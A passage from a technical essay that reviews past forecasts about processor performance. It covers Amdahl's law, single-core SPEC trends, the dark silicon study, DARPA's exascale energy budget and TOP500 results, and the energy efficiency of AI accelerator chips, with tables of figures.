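The law also affects power efficiency. When 95 per cent of a program can run in parallel on 64 cores, the cores do useful work only about a quarter of the time, and any left switched on while idle waste power.

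Amdahl's law describes one task of fixed size. It matters much less for work made up of many separate tasks, such as a web server answering thousands of people at once. A second core may not speed up the response to any one person, but it may still let the server handle twice as many people. The difference between finishing one job sooner and finishing more jobs explains much of what the later forecasts got right and wrong.

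### The warning to programmers

Sequential programs, which carry out their instructions one after another on a single core, had run faster on every new processor without programmers changing them. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Herb Sutter (2005), who worked on programming tools at Microsoft and chaired the C++ standards committee, told programmers that this was about to stop. He wrote that chip makers had "run out of room with most of their traditional approaches" to making processors faster.

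False Positives' *TANSTAAFL* (2005), a blog post from the January before the article was printed, summarizes the argument. For thirty years, performance gains had come from higher clock speeds, better ways of executing instructions and larger caches, all of which sped up sequential code. In the near future they would come from multithreading, more cores and larger caches, and only the caches would do much for sequential code. Sutter and the computer scientist James Larus made the same case that year in ACM Queue, writing that the new machines would all be parallel and that software development would have to change in major ways.

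In 2011 the National Research Council forecast that the performance of a single processor, which had grown about a hundredfold per decade until 2004, would grow about twofold per decade from then until 2020. It measured performance by clock rate, which it considered the most important factor, and took the future rates from the ITRS. It estimated that processors in 2010 were already about ten times slower than they would have been on the old trend, and that by 2020 they would be about 100 times slower.

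### How fast single cores actually improved

The usual measure is SPEC, a set of benchmark programs that the industry revises every few years. Its integer programs, which do little arithmetic on fractions, represent ordinary software. The Council reported that scores on them rose by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years before the slowdown. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a growth rate to the results for each release of the benchmark.

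| Release of the benchmark | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 26.2% | 3.0 years |
| 1995 | 25.9% | 3.0 years |
| 2000 | 14.2% | 5.2 years |
| 2007 | 13.9% | 5.3 years |
| 2017 | 10.5% | 6.9 years |

The rates for the 1990s are about half the Council's, probably because the Council followed the leading processors of each year, while a line fitted through all published results also includes the slower machines sold alongside them. This difference makes the exact size of the fall too uncertain to rely on. The direction and timing are clear in both accounts, with the drop appearing in the 2000 release, which was in use as the race for higher clock speeds ended.

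Single-core performance kept growing, though. At 13.9 per cent a year, a core becomes 3.7 times as fast in a decade, and at 10.5 per cent it becomes 2.7 times as fast. The Council's twofold forecast was therefore too low by less than a factor of two, which is very good for a forecast of this kind and far closer than the hundredfold growth that many people still expected. Sutter was right that speedups requiring no changes to software would shrink and that caches would keep supplying some of them. His title overstated the case a little, since sequential programs still run faster on newer processors without being rewritten.

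Clock rate turned out to be a poor predictor of performance. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) analyses 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 and finds that the SPEC score rises with memory bandwidth to the power of 0.72, but with clock frequency only to the power of 0.2. The range of frequencies in the sample accounts for a difference of about 22 per cent in the score, while the range of memory bandwidths accounts for a factor of two.

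This probably overstates the role of memory. A system with faster memory is usually also newer, with larger caches and better prediction of what a program will do next, and the analysis separates processors by product family, not by year of design. A processor can also exceed its rated frequency when only one core is busy, so the test may not have run at the rated speed. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that performance stops improving when clock speed does.

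### What the slowdown cost software makers and users

Software makers had come to rely on the earlier growth in processor performance. According to the National Research Council, they used it to add features, and to add security and reliability without slowing existing functions. They wrote in languages that run more slowly but save programmers time. They also designed products that were too demanding for the machines then available, expecting the hardware to catch up.

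When processor performance grew 50 per cent a year, a program that ran ten times too slowly would be fast enough on new processors in under six years. At the later rate of 10.5 per cent, it would take 23 years, which is further ahead than most software companies can plan.

The alternative was to rewrite programs to use several cores. In 2011 the National Research Council found that developers had managed reasonably well with two or even four cores by running a separate task on each. They had mostly not split up single tasks, and experience had shown that converting existing sequential code was "exceedingly difficult in general". The exceptions were in fields where the work came in many similar pieces or where specialists could put in the effort. The Council named some scientific applications, as well as commercial search and transaction processing. Most other software companies had large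 amounts of sequential code that would gain little from new hardware unless someone rewrote it.

The effect on users is less obvious. One reader of Shape of Code commented that a high-end PC of 2025 was about twice as fast as one bought seven years earlier, whereas speed used to double in two years. The comment is an anecdote, but it matches the fitted rate of 10.5 per cent a year almost exactly. The same reader used to keep three generations of discarded but working PCs in a closet, and now saw no functional difference between old and new machines for most of what people do. For such users, slower progress mainly means that a computer lasts longer, but people who run demanding sequential programs do not get this benefit.

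### Dark silicon

The first forecast left open how much faster parallel software could get if programmers did everything asked of them. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) gave the most detailed answer. In a 2013 interview with the AI safety organisation MIRI, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh defined dark silicon as the part of a chip that has to stay switched off at all times because there is not enough power to run it.

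The group wanted to know whether processors in 2024 would have 32 times the performance of those of 2008, as five doublings would give. They started from a four-core Intel chip of the 45-nanometre generation, from the Nehalem design family. Its four cores occupied 111 square millimetres, not counting the larger caches, and had a power budget of 125 watts. They kept both figures fixed for every later generation down to 8 nanometres. They then combined three models, one of transistors, one of single cores and one of whole chips.

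#### The device model

The device model describes how a transistor's speed, voltage and power change with each generation. The group ran the whole analysis twice, once with the 2010 ITRS projections and once with more cautious ones from Borkar.

| Change from 45 nm to 8 nm | ITRS | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which 8 nm arrives | 2024 | 2018 |
| Clock frequency | × 3.85 | × 1.34 |
| Supply voltage | × 0.62 | × 0.84 |
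| Capacitance | × 0.08 | × 0.24 |
| Power of a given core | × 0.12 | × 0.22 |

The power figures come from applying the switching-power formula to the other rows, as in 3.85 × 0.62² × 0.08 ≈ 0.12. Over the same five generations, a core shrinks to about 1/32 of its original area.

A rough calculation with these factors shows where dark silicon comes from. At 8 nanometres, 128 Nehalem cores would fit into the area that four used to occupy. Each would need 3.75 watts in the ITRS case, so a 125-watt budget would run 33 of them. In the conservative case each would need 6.9 watts, and the same budget would run 18. In both cases the rest of the area would be dark.

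The ITRS column reflected the old optimism about clock speeds, scaling a 3.06-gigahertz Intel core of 2008 to 11.78 gigahertz on less than 2 watts. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues knew this was implausible and wrote that there was consensus against such efficiency. They used the figures to show that even very generous assumptions gave a disappointing result.

#### The core model

Instead of Nehalem cores, a designer can choose smaller ones that use less energy per instruction. To see what choices were available, the group collected the SPEC scores and power ratings of 152 processors. They then fitted curves to 20 Intel and AMD processors at 45 nanometres. One curve gives the least power that a core needs for a given score, and another gives the least area.

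On the power curve, a core with a score of 20 needs 9.6 watts and a core with a score of 40 needs about 30 watts, so doubling the speed takes about three times the power. The core's area grows from 14 to 33 square millimetres. The group picked 100 designs along these curves and used the device model to scale each one to later generations.

The forecasts did not include any improvement in core design. In them, a 2024 core would do the same work per clock cycle as a 2008 core and would be faster only because of a higher clock speed.

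#### The multicore model

The number of cores on the chip is either the area budget divided by the area of one core or the power budget divided by the power of one core, whichever is smaller. The simplest version of the model then uses Amdahl's law to calculate the speed-up. A second version also includes cache size, memory bandwidth and the time cores spend waiting for data.

The group applied it to the 12 programs of PARSEC, a benchmark of highly parallel applications, whose parallel share ranged from 75 to 99.99 per cent. They tried chips with a few strong cores, like ordinary processors, and chips with many weak ones, like graphics processors. They tried four ways of arranging the cores, for example with one large core for the sequential part of a program and many small ones for the rest. For each program and generation, a search added cores one at a time until the chip ran out of area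 or power or the program stopped getting faster, and then kept the best chip it had found.

### What the model predicted

| At 8 nm, compared with the four-core chip of 2008 | ITRS | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up, ordinary processor | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Average speed-up, chip like a graphics processor | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed-up of the best single program | 46.6 | 10.9 |

The best average was a quarter of the target of 32. The group expected chips to reach 22 nanometres within a year, and forecast that 21 per cent of the area for cores would be dark at that size and more than half at 8 nanometres. The group considered the conservative column more realistic.

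The yearly rate depends on the date assumed for the 8-nanometre generation. The original paper spreads the factor of 7.9 over the years to 2024, which comes to 16 per cent a year. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a revised version the group published in 2013, dates the same generation to 2018, which gives 23 per cent a year. Chips labelled 7 nanometres went on sale in 2018, although by then such labels no longer described the actual size of anything on the chip.

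The group tested power and parallelism separately and found that both limited speed-up. When they kept the 125-watt budget and assumed that programmers had made every program 99 per cent parallel, most programs reached a speed-up of only about 15, even with ITRS transistors. When they left the programs as they were and raised the budget to as much as 500 watts, 8 of the 12 still gained no more than tenfold. Only 4 had enough parallelism to keep up with the doubling, even in principle.

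Programs therefore could not have used some of the "dark" area in the results anyway. In the 2013 version, for example, the ideal chip at 8 nanometres has 442 cores, but 35 cores give 90 per cent of its average speed-up. Under conservative assumptions about transistor scaling, 20 cores are enough to reach 90 per cent.

The group concluded that if adding cores stopped being worthwhile by 2014, the multicore era would have lasted nine years. Chip makers would then have little reason to pay for new manufacturing generations, and Moore's law might end within three to five years for economic reasons, well before manufacturing reached its limits.

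### What server processors did instead

Moore's law and the growth in core counts both continued past 2016. In 2026 ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, was benchmarking the AmpereOne, a server chip with 192 cores. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server processor from 2024, also has 192. The table compares the EPYC 9965 with the assumptions of 2011.

| | Model of 2011 | AMD EPYC 9965 |
|---|---|---|
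| Power | 125 W for the cores | 500 W for the whole processor |
| Silicon | One chip of fixed size | 12 chips with cores, 1 for connections |
| Cores | Typically fewer than 64 | 192 |
| Clock frequency | 4.3 to 12 GHz | 2.25 GHz, up to 3.7 GHz at times |

The power budget changed most. In 2011 the National Research Council called 130 watts the physical limit for cooling a processor with air, and the history of the previous decade supported assuming that power would stay near that figure. But the limit depended on heat sink size, fan speed and the area over which the heat was spread. Server owners were willing to pay for more of all three, because replacing four 125-watt processors with one 500-watt processor saves money on the rest of the machine. Spending more on cooling could therefore raise the limit that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had treated as fixed.

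Processors also grew in total silicon area. A manufacturer cannot make a single chip much larger than about 850 square millimetres, and a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. Makers got round both problems with chiplets, which are smaller chips that sit side by side in one package and work as a single processor. A defect then ruins only one chiplet. Each processor can contain far more silicon, and its heat comes off a larger surface.

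Nehalem cores ran at 3.2 gigahertz, and in the model their successors ran faster still. The cores of the EPYC 9965 actually run more slowly than Nehalem's when all of them are busy, and get about 2.6 watts each, against 31 for each Nehalem core. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed the forecast within months, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*.

Lowering the clock frequency is one way to keep more of a chip running within its power limit. If the voltage cannot fall, twice as many cores at half the frequency use the same switching power and do the same amount of arithmetic. But a slower clock does not lengthen the time a core spends waiting for data from memory. Programs that wait a lot therefore lose less than half their speed on each core, and the larger number of slow cores does more work in total. The 2011 model left out such chips because it considered only cores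 running at the highest frequency their voltage allowed.

Designers also kept improving the cores themselves, which the model ruled out. Its conservative version has a single core gaining 34 per cent in speed over ten years. Shape of Code found gains of 13.9 per cent a year for the 2007 benchmark release, which would compound to a 3.7-fold gain over the same period. Single-core speed matters even for parallel programs, because their sequential part runs on one core and, by Amdahl's law, limits the overall speedup. The 2013 version calls for more efficient cores as one way to close the gap, and its main error was to treat the lack of them as the default.

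The forecast was more accurate for the kind of programs it modelled. By 2024 the largest mainstream desktop processors had 16 to 24 cores, close to the 20 that gave nearly all the benefit in the conservative case. Desktop buyers want single programs to finish sooner, and the number of cores in their machines levelled off much as the model implied. Servers with 192 cores mostly run many programs for many people. The group did not model that work, but expected competition for memory and network bandwidth to limit it too. They wrote that dark silicon would appear wherever less than 99 per cent of the work was effectively parallel.

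Strictly testing the forecast factor of 7.9 would require running the same 12 programs on a 2024 processor within 125 watts. The EPYC 9965 has 48 times as many cores as the four-core Nehalem and uses roughly four times the power, so it has about 12 times as many cores per watt. On perfectly parallel work, that alone would exceed 7.9, and each core is also faster than a Nehalem core. But the comparison favours the newer chip, because 7.9 is an average over programs that are far from perfectly parallel and AMD had a manufacturing process much more advanced than 8 nanometres.

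The share of dark silicon is even harder to check, because chip makers do not sell processors with half their area permanently off. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought makers would more likely build smaller chips. Instead, makers filled some of the area with cache, which needs little power for its size, and some with special-purpose circuits, such as video decoders, which run only when a program needs them. Modern processors also switch off idle cores and give their share of the power to the busy ones. These designs stay within the power limit that the model described, but they do not look like chips that are half useless.

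In the original paper's projection for ray tracing, a way of drawing images that splits into a huge number of independent calculations, the best chip at 8 nanometres had 4,864 small cores, and only 8 per cent of its area was dark. The group mentioned in passing that graphics chips had another advantage, because their makers had been letting the power budget rise gradually. Work that was almost entirely parallel could still use nearly all the transistors that a new generation supplied, and accelerators for such work became the main use for silicon that ordinary programs would have left dark.

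## The 20-megawatt budget for an exascale supercomputer

Supercomputers link thousands of processors to work on one problem, so their designers faced the power limit at the scale of a whole machine room. In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked 22 specialists, led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame, whether anyone could build a machine by 2015 that did 10^18 operations a second. The group included Borkar and Bill Dally, then at Stanford University and later chief scientist of Nvidia. Its September 2008 report, reprinted in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010), concluded that existing technology trends would not make this possible, mainly because of energy. The first such machine appeared on the public rankings in 2022. Its successors now use less energy per operation than DARPA allowed, but only on programs that seldom wait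 for memory.

### Twenty picojoules per operation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and a machine that performs 10^18 of them per second runs at one exaflop. The fastest machines in 2008 were just reaching a thousandth of that speed. By convention, a machine is exascale if it passes one exaflop on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a very large set of linear equations.

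DARPA capped the 2015 machine at 500 racks and 20 megawatts for the computing equipment, at a time when a large supercomputer drew 4 to 6 megawatts. Dividing the power by the rate gives the energy available for each operation:

20,000,000 watts / 10^18 operations per second = 20 picojoules

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. Those 20 picojoules per operation must cover the arithmetic, the memory, the links between racks and everything else in the machine. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), a review by a panel of scientists who advise the US government, notes that at an exaflop, every picojoule per operation adds a megawatt. Supercomputer rankings use the inverse measure, so 20 picojoules per operation becomes 50 gigaflops per watt.

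Supercomputers of the time were far from meeting this budget. The commodity supercomputer that Kogge's group used as its baseline drew 2.5 megawatts for a peak of 127 teraflops (trillions of FLOP/s), or about 20,000 picojoules per operation. In a November 2008 talk, *An Overview of Exascale Architecture Challenges*, Sterling and Kogge estimated that an exaflop machine made from then-current parts would draw around 5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

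### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

The arithmetic looked achievable within the power budget, but moving data to the circuits was a harder problem. Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, recalls that the circuits for one operation used about 70 picojoules at the time of the study, and that he expected engineers to reduce that to between 5 and 10 within a decade.

Each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so 192 bits have to move. Each bit travels as a change of voltage on a wire, and longer wires take more energy to charge. The group estimated that a very efficient conventional link between a processor and a separate memory chip would use about 2 picojoules per bit. Moving all 192 bits over that link would take 384 picojoules, 19 times the whole budget for an operation. Stacking the memory directly on the processor could cut the energy to 0.02 picojoules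 per bit or less, which is under 4 picojoules for all 192 bits.

Reading data from the far side of the machine takes much more energy. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, breaks one such read into 18 steps. The request misses in the nearby caches, crosses the chip, goes through routers three times and crosses another processor chip before it reaches the right memory chip. The data then has to travel all the way back.

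General-purpose processors also use a lot of energy to select the next operation. *Exascale Computing* (Borkar, 2013) found that a machine drawing about 3 kilowatts used 100 watts for arithmetic and 2,500 watts for overheads. Kogge estimated the total for a conventional 2015 design at 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation. JASON calculated that fetching one 64-bit number from memory for every operation would take 1.3 gigawatts at an exaflop with the hardware of the time, and still 320 megawatts with 2020 hardware.

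### Three designs on paper

Kogge's group worked out what an exaflop machine would look like if builders extended existing designs and if they started from scratch.

The first of the evolutionary designs used ordinary server processors at full speed, as in Cray's machines. The group let the number of cores grow with transistor density, held the voltage nearly flat and allowed each core to do more arithmetic per clock step. It was unsure how power use would change for the memory and the routers, which already took a third of the total, so it made two projections. The optimistic one kept the power of each router and memory chip constant regardless of traffic, while the pessimistic one kept the energy per bit constant, so that power grew in step with speed. The group expected the actual figure to fall in between. The other evolutionary design followed IBM's Blue Gene/L, which packed together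 many slow, low-power chips. Kogge concluded in 2009 that evolutionary designs would reach an exaflop around 2020 at best, with little memory and using more than 20 megawatts.

The clean-sheet design was largely Dally's work. Each processor chip had 742 simple cores running at 1.5 gigahertz, with four arithmetic units per core, and connected directly to 16 memory chips. Dally assumed a supply of 0.5 volts, about half the level at which the voltage of ordinary chips had stopped falling, and accepted slower and more error-prone circuits. Twelve processor chips made a group, 32 groups filled a rack, and 583 racks made an exaflop. The machine would draw 67 or 68 megawatts (Kogge's slides give both), more than three times the limit.

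Even this estimate was optimistic, because the design assumed that only one operation in four would need data from a nearby cache, that one fetch in 12 would go to the attached memory chips, and that one in 40 would go to another module. Kogge wrote in 2011 that real programs always need more than this, and that a later study put the power nearer 500 megawatts. Other early estimates varied as widely. Slides from NERSC, the US Energy Department's computing centre at Berkeley, list 130 megawatts from a department report that extended existing designs, and a provisional 60 megawatts from DARPA's group, including 20 for memory.

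### Memory, concurrency and reliability

The group named three obstacles besides energy, and each was partly a consequence of it.

The clean-sheet design had room for only 3.6 petabytes of memory because memory chips use power too. That is 0.0036 bytes for each FLOP/s, whereas recent supercomputers had 0.14 to 0.3. The group thought an exascale machine would need about 10 petabytes to finish the HPL benchmark in a reasonable time, and ten times that to handle as wide a range of problems as the machines of 2008 did.

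Because clock speeds had stopped rising, faster machines needed more concurrency, meaning more operations performed at once. At around a gigahertz, reaching 10^18 operations a second takes about a billion operations per clock cycle, and programmers would have to find that much parallel work. Kogge noted that realistic programs already used only 5 to 10 per cent of a supercomputer's peak speed, and he expected that fraction to fall sharply as cores multiplied.

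The clean-sheet design was less reliable because it had more than 4 million chips and ran at low voltage. Long calculations save a copy of memory to disk at intervals so that they can restart from the last copy after a fault. The group calculated that each copy would take 10 to 20 minutes even with every disk writing at full speed, and feared that the machine would fail about that often. JASON made a crude projection that an exascale machine would run for only tens of minutes between interruptions, but noted that there was little data on failures.

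### Dates that slipped

In 2011 Kogge wrote in IEEE Spectrum that an exaflop machine "might not be possible anytime in the foreseeable future". He was less gloomy at the end of the article, where he called for a coordinated effort lasting a decade or more. Government planners had already moved the target. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* reports on a December 2009 workshop that discussed exascale computers by 2018. A Berkeley Lab planning table gives 2018 or 2019 for a machine that uses 20 megawatts and has 64 petabytes of memory.

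JASON's April 2013 forecast was the best of them. The panel thought it likely that someone could build a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop, using no more than 20 megawatts, in six to ten years (2019 to 2023). It added that the machine would have limited memory and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory), and so might not suit much of the Energy Department's own work.

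Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed an exaflop on the HPL benchmark in 2022. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers twice a year, lists it as the first American machine to do so. China may have reached an exaflop earlier, since it is known to have several exascale machines that it did not enter in the ranking (insideHPC, *TOP500*, 2025). JUPITER in Germany became the first listed exascale system outside the United States in November 2025, and LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. The November 2026 ranking has the same ten machines at the top (TOP500, 2026).

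### How the energy came down

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is second on the TOP500 list with 1.809 exaflops. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives its efficiency as 60.94 gigaflops per watt, or 16.4 picojoules per operation. The whole machine therefore draws about 30 megawatts, but one exaflop at that efficiency would draw 16.4 megawatts, which is within the 20-megawatt budget. KAIROS, a much smaller machine of 3.05 petaflops, holds the efficiency record. It reached 73.28 gigaflops per watt in 2025 and still ranked first in June 2026. The next two machines in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) have the same architecture as KAIROS but are slightly less efficient because they are larger.

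| Machine or design | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|
| Baseline machine of the 2008 study | about 20,000 |
| Exaflop machine from the parts of 2008 | about 5,000 |
| Clean-sheet design of the 2008 study | 67 |
| DARPA's budget | 20 |
| El Capitan | 16.4 |
| KAIROS | 13.6 |

El Capitan and KAIROS earned their figures on HPL. The baseline and the clean-sheet design use peak speed, which flatters them a little.

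Frontier and El Capitan do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for one kind of work. Theirs are AMD graphics processors, which spend far less energy on control than general-purpose cores do. The 2008 group had not treated accelerators as a separate route, but by 2014, when Kogge and Resnick published *Yearly Update*, machines that used them had become a separate class. Both supercomputers also use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package, so most data travels only millimetres. They have far less memory for each operation than the planners of 2009 hoped for.

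Dally's clean-sheet design already had much of this, with simple cores at a modest clock speed and a small amount of memory right next to them. Better manufacturing could account for most of the remaining gap. At the old two-year pace, the seven years from 2015 to 2022 would include three and a half generations. If each cut the energy by the National Research Council's factor of 1.4, 67 picojoules would fall to about 21. The match is close partly by luck, because the design assumed an unusually low voltage and very few memory accesses. Still, it suggests that the group had identified the right constraint and roughly the right size for it, but that the 2015 date was too early.

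LineShine has no separate accelerators, only 304-core processors, and reaches 80 per cent of its theoretical peak on HPL, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Each processor delivers 60.3 teraflops at 690 watts, according to Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC'26* (2026). The machine's core count implies 45,360 processors, which would draw 31 megawatts on their own. The 20-megawatt budget, like the 125-watt limit on a server chip, was what a buyer thought reasonable to pay for, and later buyers paid for more. The forecast of a billion simultaneous operations also held up, since LineShine at its peak completes about 1.8 billion per cycle of its 1.55-gigahertz clock.

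### What HPL leaves out

HPL needs unusually little memory bandwidth for the amount of arithmetic it does. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 operations on a table of n² numbers, so each number takes part in about 2n/3 operations. If the table fills 10 petabytes, n is about 35 million and each number is used about 24 million times. A processor can load one block into its cache and perform many operations on it before writing it back to memory.

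Many scientific programs do not behave like this. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) represents them better, because it solves equations whose matrix is nearly all zeros and repeatedly sweeps through the nonzero entries. The processor does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each entry before it has to fetch the next, so the score depends largely on memory bandwidth. TOP500 (2026) lists both results side by side.

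| Machine | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Fugaku, a Japanese machine designed with more memory bandwidth per operation, beats Frontier on HPCG despite having a third of Frontier's HPL speed. Aurora, another American exascale machine, reaches only 5.61 petaflops on HPCG.

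El Capitan probably draws less than its full 30 megawatts while running HPCG, but at that power each operation would use about 1,700 picojoules. That is 85 times DARPA's budget and within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules that Kogge had given for conventional designs. JASON's warning about the Energy Department's own programs was sound, because reaching an exaflop on them would take a machine nearly 60 times as fast as El Capitan.

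## AI chips and the floor on energy per operation

El Capitan met DARPA's energy budget largely because it does its arithmetic on graphics processors. Similar chips train and run AI models. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, increased the speed of a single chip on AI work roughly a thousandfold in about ten years. Designers cannot repeat most of the changes behind that gain, and several forecasts since 2019 have predicted that progress in AI chips will soon stop. In late 2026 the chips were still becoming about 40 per cent more efficient each year. The most detailed estimate of the physical limit for present technology is about 200 times the efficiency of the leading chip of 2023.

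### Where an ordinary core spends its energy

Adding two 16-bit integers takes about 0.03 picojoules on a 28-nanometre chip. The ARM Cortex-A15, a general-purpose core of that period, uses about 250 picojoules per instruction. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) concluded from these figures that 99.99 per cent of the energy is overhead. The core has to fetch and decode the instruction, find the numbers it needs and keep track of the other instructions in progress.

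The numbers themselves also have to travel. Dally gave these energies, mostly for the 45-nanometre generation:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers with fractions | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers with fractions | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits | 5 |
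| Read 32 bits from a larger memory on the same chip | 50 |
| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 |

Fetching two 32-bit numbers from a separate memory chip and multiplying them takes about 1,284 picojoules, of which the multiplication uses 0.3 per cent.

Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, let designers avoid much of this energy use. The networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, in an order that hardly depends on the data. One instruction can therefore start a large batch of operations, spreading its overhead over all of them. Dally put the overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on Nvidia's chips, which gives the following shares.

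| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiplications with their results added | 6 | 83% |
| Multiplication of two small 16-bit matrices | 110 | 21% |
| Multiplication of two small 8-bit matrices | 160 | 16% |

Accelerators also use each number several times after fetching it from memory. In Google's AI chips, called TPUs, the arithmetic units form a grid, and each number passes from one unit to its neighbour without going back to memory. The chips also need very little control circuitry. The second TPU, from 2017, devotes 39 per cent of its area to arithmetic and 2 per cent to control, compared with 21 per cent and 30 per cent in a core of Intel's Skylake processors.

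### The thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations a second on neural networks. Its H100, announced in 2022, can do 4,000 trillion. Dally split the gain into four factors that multiply to 1,000:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Better transistors | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Shorter number formats gave AI chips their largest savings in energy per operation. Multiplying two n-bit numbers by the method taught in school takes n² one-bit multiplications, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the circuit's energy use by a factor of about 16. Neural networks tolerate the rounding because their answers depend on many small contributions, none of which has to be precise.

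The complex instructions are the matrix instructions in the table above. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The H100 can do this when two of every four numbers in a model's matrices are zero, so the factor of 2 applies only to models that engineers have trimmed to fit that pattern.

In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia article on the talk, Merritt notes that the move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing accounts for only the factor of 2.5. The fast growth of GPU performance is nicknamed "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

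Dally's thousandfold gain is in speed, and part of it came from using more power. The K20X drew up to 235 watts and the H100 draws up to 700, so operations per joule rose about 340-fold at peak, or 170-fold for models that cannot use sparsity.

### What designers can do again

Reducing instruction overhead is the clearest example of a gain that can be made only once. Overhead accounts for 16 per cent of the energy used by the best matrix instruction in Dally's table, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by less than a fifth.

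Number formats offer somewhat more room to save energy. Going from 8 bits to 4 can cut the energy of a multiplication to as little as a quarter, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100, already support 4-bit numbers. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and removing any more bits reduces accuracy. Dally proposed making better use of the few bits that remain. One way is to space the values logarithmically, close together near zero and far apart for large numbers, which reduces the worst rounding error in a 4-bit format from 33 per cent to 9. Another is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale.

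Nvidia's researchers tested the separate scales on a 0.153-square-millimetre chip, which reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, about 17 times the H100's peak figure for 8-bit work. It did so at 0.46 volts, well below the voltage of ordinary chips, and at the slow end of its clock range of 152 to 1,760 megahertz. A product running that slowly would need far more silicon to do the same work per second, and it would also have to power its memory and its links to other chips.

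Better transistors still help, but less with each generation. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that moving an AI chip from 12 nanometres to 3 makes it at most 2.9 times as fast on typical AI work, where the traditional reading of Moore's law would suggest eightfold. From 7 nanometres to 3, the gain is 1.45-fold. Part of the work waits for memory, whose speed does not depend on the process used for the processor. Power is a further difficulty:

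| Relative to 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a given circuit | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power of a given circuit | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |

Between 5 and 3 nanometres, the circuits shrink by more than a third but use no less power. The article argues that specialised design can make up for this, and it models a 12-nanometre chip that outperforms Nvidia's 7- and 5-nanometre products on AI work. However, a chip maker can make this gain only once.

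Dally expected the pace to continue anyway, with the next gains coming from shorter and better number formats, more sparsity, more efficient on-chip communication and memory stacked on the processor.

### From 100 watts to 1,800

A chip of fixed area holds about seven times as many circuits at 3 nanometres as at 12. Each circuit uses 0.43 times as much power, so a full chip uses about three times as much. This increase is the problem behind dark silicon. AI chip makers responded by letting chip power rise far above the roughly 120 watts at which ordinary processors had settled.

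| Nvidia chip | Year | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 235 W |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 W |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 1,000 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 W |

The V100 was a very large 12-nanometre chip. Tripling its power gives about 920 watts. Rubin, a 3-nanometre design with two very large processor chips in one package, draws 900 watts per processor chip. The match is partly luck, because Rubin's clock is faster and its figure includes memory, but the rise in power is about what one would expect from the transistors.

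Server makers have air-cooled even the H100 at 700 watts, more than five times the 130 watts that the National Research Council had thought possible. The H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, less than half what the ITRS allowed for in 2003.

Beyond that point, makers moved to liquid cooling, which made the old heat limit a matter of plumbing and cost. Coolant runs through a metal plate pressed against the chip, and a litre of water takes up about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a litre of air. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes Rubin as cooled with liquid at 45°C, with the silicon at an estimated 85 to 90°C. The plate therefore carries 1,800 watts across a difference of about 43 degrees. At 130 watts, a cooler with 14 times the thermal resistance would hold the same difference.

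Higher power makes a chip faster without making each operation cheaper, although cooler silicon does save some energy. Because a hot chip leaks more, designers have to raise both its threshold voltage and its supply voltage. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from Rubin's published operating point to other temperatures:

| Coolant or radiator | Supply voltage | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 0.64 V | 0.170 J |
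| 35°C | 0.74 V | 0.204 J |
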